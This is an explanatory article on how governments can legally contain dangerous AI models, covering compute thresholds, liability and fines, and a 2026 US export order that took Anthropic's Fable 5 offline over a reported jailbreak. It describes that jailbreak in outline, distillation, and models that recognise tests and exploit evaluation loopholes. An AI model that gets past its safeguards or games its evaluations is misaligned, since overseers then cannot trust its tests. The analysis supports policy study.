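# Government enforcement of AI safety laws as a way to contain dangerous models

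## How a government can hold back an AI model

Legal containment of an AI model means using the law to stop people from building, running or spreading a dangerous model beyond set limits. Governments have long controlled medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants in similar ways. They license the makers, inspect the sites, order products off the market, and fine or prosecute people who disobey. In 2026 several governments used such tools on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, mostly for the first time. Unlike those other products, a model is a computer file, so how a government can regulate it depends heavily on who holds the file.

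### What the law has to get hold of

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A developer trains the network by feeding it text, images and other data and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the main part of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less computing power, and anyone who has that and the weights can do it.

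Some companies keep their models' weights private. Customers use these closed models through a website or a programming interface, and because the models run on the provider's computers, the provider can switch them off for everyone at once. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released", and users can remove their safeguards and run them where nobody is monitoring. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may well appear in an open-weight one within a year or so.

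Even when a model's weights stay secret, a developer can copy abilities from it through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

Governments worry about two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with a model, such as using it to break into computers or to help make a biological weapon. Hosted models have safeguards against misuse, but users can sometimes get past them with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. The 2025 update found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Loss of control happens when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The term can cover anything from a brief episode on one company's computers to a permanent, worldwide loss of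 human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for severe cases, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

A law must also define which models it covers. Regulators have increasingly used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which special duties apply. They use computation because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and providers of models above it must, among other things, evaluate them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the approach as simple and clean but imprecise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that computation is easy to measure but a poor proxy for risk, so a compute threshold should pick out models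 for a closer look but should not settle high-stakes decisions by itself. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), also note the objection that any fixed number may soon be obsolete. One reason is that developers now get much of their improvement from extra computation when a model is used, which a count of training operations misses.

### Where the law can step in

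A model passes through four stages that matter to a regulator: training, internal use, release to outsiders, and the period after release, when the company deals with the consequences of outsiders' use. Internal use covers testing, research and any other work inside the company, even if the model is never sold.

| Stage | What is happening | Tools a government could use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company is producing the weights | Licence to train; duty to report large training runs; inspection of data centres; injunction against a run |
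| Internal use | Staff and automated systems run the model inside the company | Duty to report test results and incidents; inspection; order to withhold the model from release; injunction against further use |
| Release | The company opens a hosted service or publishes the weights | Licence to release; order to withhold |
| After release | Customers use the service, or strangers hold copies | Duty to report incidents; recall; injunction; fine; criminal charge |

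A licence is permission that the company must get in advance. A duty to report requires the company to tell the state what it has found, while inspection lets officials look for themselves. An order to withhold forbids release, and a recall requires the company to take back a model already on the market. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Fines and criminal charges appear only in the last row of the table, but every other tool depends on them, because a company can ignore an order that carries no penalty.

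Training is the easiest stage for outsiders to detect because it uses so many chips. It is also the stage at which officials know least about the model, since new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Once the company is using the model internally, its employees know a good deal about it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as ones that outsiders know particularly little about. Release is the last stage at which one company's decision is enough to hold back any model, so arguments about licensing tend to focus on it. After release, the options depend on whether the model is hosted. The company can shut off a hosted model, but recalling an open-weight model means asking people it doesn't know to delete their copies.

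Companies have written some of these steps into their own rules. Twelve of them published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Under Meta's, the company will not release a model that reaches a "high" level of risk and will stop developing one that reaches a "critical" level. These steps closely resemble an order to withhold and an injunction. But the company decides whether a model has reached either level, and there have been few outside checks on compliance. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. A statute can make the same steps binding, and some laws have begun with the mildest tools, such as the transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting in California's SB 53.

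### Four conditions

To contain a model, whichever tool it picks, a government must detect the danger, have the authority to act on it, act in time, and reach every copy.

Corvane, an invented company, has trained a model that can break into the control systems of power stations without human help. The company plans to publish the model's weights in 21 days.

To contain a dangerous model, a government needs to know about the danger, have legal authority over the model, act before its release, and reach every copy. Suppose no law obliges a company, Corvane, to report its test results. Only its engineers know what its model can do, and the weights are released on schedule. If a whistleblower alerts the ministry on the first day, but the statute covers only models above a compute threshold and Corvane's is just under it, officials can only write a letter. With a lower threshold, the ministry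 can issue an order, but the company has 30 days to respond before the order takes effect, which is nine days after the planned release. If the order instead binds on day two, Corvane cancels the release, but a research partner abroad already has a copy of the weights, and the order has no force there.

In each version, three of the conditions hold and the model still gets out. If a government had a 90% chance of meeting each of the four conditions, and they were independent, it would meet all of them about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice, the conditions depend on one another. Late detection leaves less time to act, and copies can spread during each week of delay.

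Detection is probably harder than the example suggests, because Corvane's engineers already knew what their model could do. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so both the developer and the state could miss a dangerous ability.

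### Rules before the harm and liability after it

The tools described so far mostly work before anything goes wrong. Another approach is liability, under which companies can do as they like but must pay for the damage they cause. This is attractive because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and no official has to tell it how.

The standard comparison of liability and regulation is by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) names four factors that decide which works better: whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

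Knowledge usually favours liability, because a company tends to know its own risks, whereas an official has to write one rule for everybody. Running costs often favour it too. A later encyclopedia entry, *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), points out that a liability system spends money only when harm has happened. The other two factors favour regulation. A company that could not pay for the harm it caused, or that expects to escape a lawsuit, has less reason to be careful, and neither weakness matters when the state prescribes the precautions directly.

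A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this into mathematics. Let *h* be the harm an accident would cause, *y* the company's assets, and *q* the chance that someone sues successfully. A company that bore the whole cost of an accident would weigh its spending on safety against *h*. A company facing only liability weighs it against

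*q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Say an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the company owns $20 billion, and the chance of a successful suit is one half. The company will then take as much care as if the accident would cost $10 billion, a tenth of the true figure.

Regulation also has a flaw in the model. The regulator cannot tell companies apart, so it sets a single standard suited to the average one, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Using liability and regulation together is therefore often best. The standard constrains companies that liability would not influence, and liability leads the riskier ones to do more than the standard requires. But if *q* or *y* is low enough, liability adds nothing to what regulation achieves.

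Developers of frontier models know more about them than officials do, but they often cannot explain a model's behaviour or foresee how it will fail. The usual argument for liability, that companies understand their risks better than regulators, is therefore weaker here than in most industries. Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability suits ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. By that reasoning, liability looks adequate for a chatbot's bad tax advice, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen calls for direct constraints. Officials would still know less than developers when setting those constraints, and a badly designed rule can fail to reduce the danger.

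### What a fine has to be worth

Rules made in advance still need a penalty behind them, and a penalty deters only if breaking the rule is a bad bet. If a company expects to gain *G* by breaking a rule, and faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*, the fine deters when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

Suppose that releasing a model without permission would bring in $500 million, and that the state has a 10% chance of discovering the breach and enforcing the penalty. The fine must then reach $5 billion for its expected cost to match the gain. A $1 billion fine has an expected cost of only $100 million, so a company that cared only about money would release the model and treat the fine as a business expense.

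Economists often base fines on the harm a violation causes. In their encyclopedia entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) start from a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. That fine lets a company go ahead whenever its gain is larger than the harm. To contain a dangerous model, the state needs to stop the company from going ahead at all, so the expected fine must exceed the company's gain.

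Under the formula, a $5 billion fine with a 10% chance of being caught deters as well as a $1 billion fine with a 50% chance. Because inspectors cost money, Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a government could enforce the law more cheaply with few inspectors and very large fines. Deterrence weakens if courts wrongly clear some offenders and wrongly punish some companies that obeyed, because the gap between the expected fines for disobeying and obeying narrows. With both kinds of error at 10%, the fine in the example has to rise from $5 billion to $6.25 billion. Very large fines also make it harder to punish worse offenses more heavily. If an unreported training run already draws the highest possible fine, a company that has broken that rule risks no larger fine by releasing the model.

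Fines can also help the state detect breaches. A company that hides a breach in the example faces an expected fine of $500 million. If the state charges slightly less to companies that report their own breaches, they do better by reporting, and deterrence is barely weakened. Polinsky and Shavell note that early notice can also limit the damage, as when a shipper reports an oil spill while there is still time to contain it.

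The more serious trouble is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that it would have rejected had it faced the full loss. With *A* for the company's assets, the deterrence condition becomes

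*p* × min(*F*, *A*) ≥ *G*.

If the company in the earlier example owns only $2 billion, it can't pay more than that, so the expected fine is only $200 million, and raising the fine from $5 billion to $50 billion changes nothing. To deter the company, the state would have to raise the chance of detection from 10% to 25%. If the company owns $400 million, no fine would deter it even if detection were certain. The largest AI companies could pay $5 billion, but small ones adapting somebody else's model could not. Adapting a model can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case of distillation in which the fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the original training.

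One partial remedy is to punish the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. If an unlicensed release has a one in a hundred chance of causing $200 billion of damage, a penalty for the damage would have to be $200 billion, which hardly anyone could pay. A penalty for the release itself could be $2 billion, the expected damage, provided the state caught every such release. Another partial remedy is compulsory insurance, though Shavell warns that it can backfire. If insurers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful, and insurers would have to judge AI models by the same unreliable tests that everyone else uses. The threat of prison can deter managers even when their company has no assets left to take. The state can also take away a company's right to operate, which removes its means of doing harm whether or not the company calculates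 that obeying the law is in its financial interest.

Deterrence through liability assumes that someone can sue for damages after the harm. After a permanent, worldwide loss of control, there might be no working court, and perhaps no plaintiff. In the 1983 model, *q* would then be zero, and the company would spend nothing on safety, however large the harm. The model leaves out the fact that executives would be among the victims, which surely gives them some reason for caution. But they would still be weighing only their own share of the loss against a gain that may be large and soon. The law therefore has to act before a harm of that kind occurs, through licences, inspections and orders, with penalties for disobedience that courts can impose at that stage.

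## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a frontier model already in public use, and a closely related model, Claude Mythos 5. It used export controls, the laws that govern what American companies may send abroad. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described this as the first use of export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Officials cited the danger that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to break into computers.

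### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block answers that could help an attacker. Anthropic released both models on June 9 and made Fable 5 available to the general public.

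Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of what followed, based on unnamed sources on both sides. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on its researchers' jailbreak of the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

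On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, according to one of them. The Anthropic source said that on a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic kept them running. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

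Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that it did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

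Counts of how long the episode lasted differ by a day because Fable 5 came back the day after the order ended. The order was in force for 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, and customers went without Fable 5 for about 19 days.

### How an export rule became an off switch

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and applies them through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally it publishes a list of controlled items, and companies need a licence to send those items to certain places. The Biden administration added some model weights to the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it was dropping the rule.

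BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which binds the company immediately, without the public notice and comment that come before an ordinary rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter, by contrast, applied to all foreign nationals worldwide.

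Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

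The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b). The rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting a Canadian engineer read controlled chip designs in San Francisco counts as exporting them to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

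Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the letter also threatened criminal charges. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The worldwide shutdown resulted partly from how Anthropic ran its business, since a service that already verified citizenship might have stayed open to some customers.

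No other department reviewed the order before Lutnick sent it. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, confirmed this at a House budget hearing and said the law required no such review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

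It is debatable whether the law required a review. On June 18, four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They cited § 4817(b)(2)(B), which they read as requiring an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. If they are right, Lutnick used a power in § 4817 without following the procedure the statute requires. Kessler's answer was about the usual practice for "is informed" letters, so it does not settle what the statute requires when such a letter also relies on § 4817.

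### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even a perfectly reviewed order would have faced a more basic objection, because export law covers things that someone sends or reveals, and Fable 5 never left Anthropic's computers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible and distinguished three things it might cover: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

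The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them at Anthropic. The models' answers fit less clearly. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. The letter also did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build.

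BIS's past guidance weakens the government's case for treating access to the models as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely on someone else's computers is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. Fable 5 customers are in much the same position as other cloud customers, because they type prompts and get text back without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 BIS also explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology.

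The government's best reply is distillation. If a rival can train a copy on a model's answers, then access gradually gives away some of the technology. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. The deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can work back from object code to source code. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make model access one.

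This argument is strong on how to read the rule but weaker on risk, because reverse engineering a program is slow, while distillation can need very little data. A legislator might reasonably want to control access for that reason, but the question in June was whether Congress had already given Commerce that power.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, five months before the June order, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may control, which suggests that many members thought BIS did not already have that power. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, when the Commerce Secretary determines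 that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That definition would cover most of what the June order tried to do, at least if a model counts as a controlled item.

The bill does not prove that the power was missing, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt. The think tank IAPS's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority over advanced chips that Chinese customers rent through the cloud. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put three other export-control bills into the annual defence package, including one that would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Even if that bill passes, the status of a hosted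 model will remain unclear.

The government's choice of regulation was also odd. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence services in named countries, but the order covered hospitals in Britain and programmers in Canada. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for basing a worldwide ban on that worry. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend the ban's breadth as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users. The legal case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

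On June 23, an Anthropic customer sued over the order in federal court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It described the harm from losing Fable 5 as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute and that the model and its answers were informational materials, which US sanctions law protects. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case ended without a ruling on whether prompting a hosted model is an export, so Commerce can use the same theory again.

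### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the administration's side in a post on X on June 13, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly", Sacks said, and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He added that Anthropic could hardly call a way around the safeguards unimportant when it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

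Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its June 12 statement. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it with the US and British governments, had produced no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

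After two more weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The June 12 statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic said every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Most outside opinion on the technical question favoured Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it, because the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Neither source is fully independent, because Anthropic had given Moussouris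 the report and Spencer Fane had represented Legion.

The administration may also have had evidence that it did not publish. Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear why they suspected this, and Anthropic said that officials never raised it in their conversations with the company about the jailbreak.

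The two sides also disagreed about how much chance the government gave Anthropic to respond. Officials said they spent hours asking the company to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort, while Anthropic's side described a 90-minute ultimatum with no explanation. These accounts are partly compatible. Officials may well have argued with the company all morning without showing it the evidence, and a company that thinks a jailbreak is trivial will probably not take its main product offline because of a phone call.

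Anthropic also doubted, more generally, that any company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all new releases would stop. Sacks could answer that few jailbroken models are capable of serious cyberattacks. On either view, the main issue is how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools.

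After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale built around that question. It grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4 according to how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that adds no ability beyond existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other factors. The Amazon technique would presumably get a 0 based on Anthropic's test results, but it would score near the top based on Sacks's description. A shared scale would have given the two sides the same terms in June, but they would still have needed to agree on the test results.

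### The terms of the return

Anthropic got its models back online by changing a safeguard and making promises. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that an older model answers the blocked requests instead. But the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers a single technique, so it is little evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist others, and Anthropic expects people to find more.

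CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If that fairly describes their view of the older set, the government's own testers thought more highly of the safeguards than the officials who ordered the shutdown did. But the testers may have been judging resistance to jailbreaks in general, while the officials were worried about one that had already worked.

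According to Spencer Fane, the June 30 letter listed three commitments: Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

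Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define what would count as a breach, and he offered no notice, hearing or appeal. At the House hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". President Trump's executive order of June 2 had made cooperation before release voluntary, but the Anthropic case gave companies reason to be wary of declining.

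### The charge of political motive

Many people suspected that the order stemmed less from a jailbreak than from an older dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. It issued separate designations under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

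Two federal courts ruled differently on the designations. A court in California provisionally blocked the § 3252 designation in March. In August it ruled that the designation was invalid under the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined in April to pause the § 4713 designation and upheld it 2–1 in late September. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could influence software the government relied on, because it trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had violated its right to free speech.

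Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

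The Pentagon and the Commerce Department seem to have wanted opposite things in these disputes. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's continuing control over its models as a danger, while Commerce depended on that control. Its order would have achieved little if Anthropic had been unable to switch the models off.

Some evidence suggests a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme national-security caution.

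Sacks said that anyone who connected the order to the earlier disputes was wrong, and that the administration valued Anthropic's technology. Officials told Axios that they had left other models alone because none of them reached the level of Mythos. Other facts also suggest that the disputes were not the reason for the order. The warning came from Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and no obvious reason to hurt it. Commerce lifted the order within three weeks. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

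The charge is unproven on this evidence. The August ruling found that the Pentagon had retaliated, but Commerce is a different department and acted under a different law. Outsiders would struggle to establish Commerce's motive either way, because it acted through a private letter without published criteria. With a written standard and test results, critics could have checked whether the government would have treated another company's model the same way.

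The risk of political misuse goes beyond this case, because a government that can switch off a company's main product without stating a standard has leverage over that company in every other dispute. Bove pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid further conflict. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after this.

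Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. If reporting a weakness might lead to a shutdown, a company has a reason to report less. Officials would then learn of fewer dangers, which can make containment harder.

In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had proposed a different arrangement, in which the government could block a frontier model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein called on Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Such safeguards take time, and the main advantage of the June order was its speed. A statute could keep most of that speed by letting officials act at once but requiring them to justify the order to a judge within days.

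### How the order measures up

The government learned of the jailbreak two days after launch, and only because Amazon told it. It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information or the government asked for it. The government had helped test the safeguards before launch and raised no objection, so an outside company found something that the government's testers had missed or considered harmless.

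The government's authority to issue the order was never really tested, because Anthropic obeyed while saying it disagreed, and the only lawsuit ended early. A company that defied the letter and went to court might have won on the cloud-computing argument, but its managers would have risked prosecution in the meantime.

The order worked very quickly. The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call and less than five hours after the letter. But Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and the order could not take back answers that users had saved, including any that someone might use for distillation.

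The order cut off every customer because Anthropic hosted the models. The weights stayed where they were, and Anthropic's American staff could still run the models internally. Rival models also stayed on the market. According to Anthropic, anyone could have got the ability shown in Amazon's report from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 that same evening. If officials were worried about the stronger abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, the order did stop customers from reaching them, though Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak had not unlocked those abilities.

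A future order of this kind may reach fewer of the models in use. Several European politicians took the shutdown as a reason to stop depending on American models. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 French presidential election, called it a "wake-up call", and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. If European governments build their own frontier models, or run open-weight ones on their own computers, the US Commerce Department will not be able to switch those off just by sending a letter.

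## US government review of models before release

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a milder procedure for the same kind of model. Under the order, the government invites AI companies to let it examine their most capable models before outsiders get access. Participation is officially voluntary. Within a month, critics were calling the arrangement a de facto licence, and members of Congress had begun drafting laws on how to oversee frontier models.

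### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the provisions on frontier models. Trump gave a group of departments led by the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the director also sets the standard.

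The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Many news summaries describe the period simply as the 30 days before release.

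The benchmark covers only hacking. Section 3 does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, so a model that tended to deceive its operators but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The timetable also depends on release, so a company can train a model and use it internally for as long as it likes without showing it to anyone.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to require a licence, but they can still use other laws. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers and creates no rights enforceable in court. Commerce therefore did not break the order when it used export law against Anthropic, and a company could not sue on the ground that the voluntary review had become compulsory.

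As Just Security explained, the president could have created a licence only under an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order still builds the hardest part of a mandatory system, a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

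OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a government review before the framework existed. On June 26, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

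The requirements OpenAI had to meet to get clearance were unclear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, said that nobody knew them, including the administration.

The White House finished the framework around August 1 and decided not to publish it, although the order did not require secrecy. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework.

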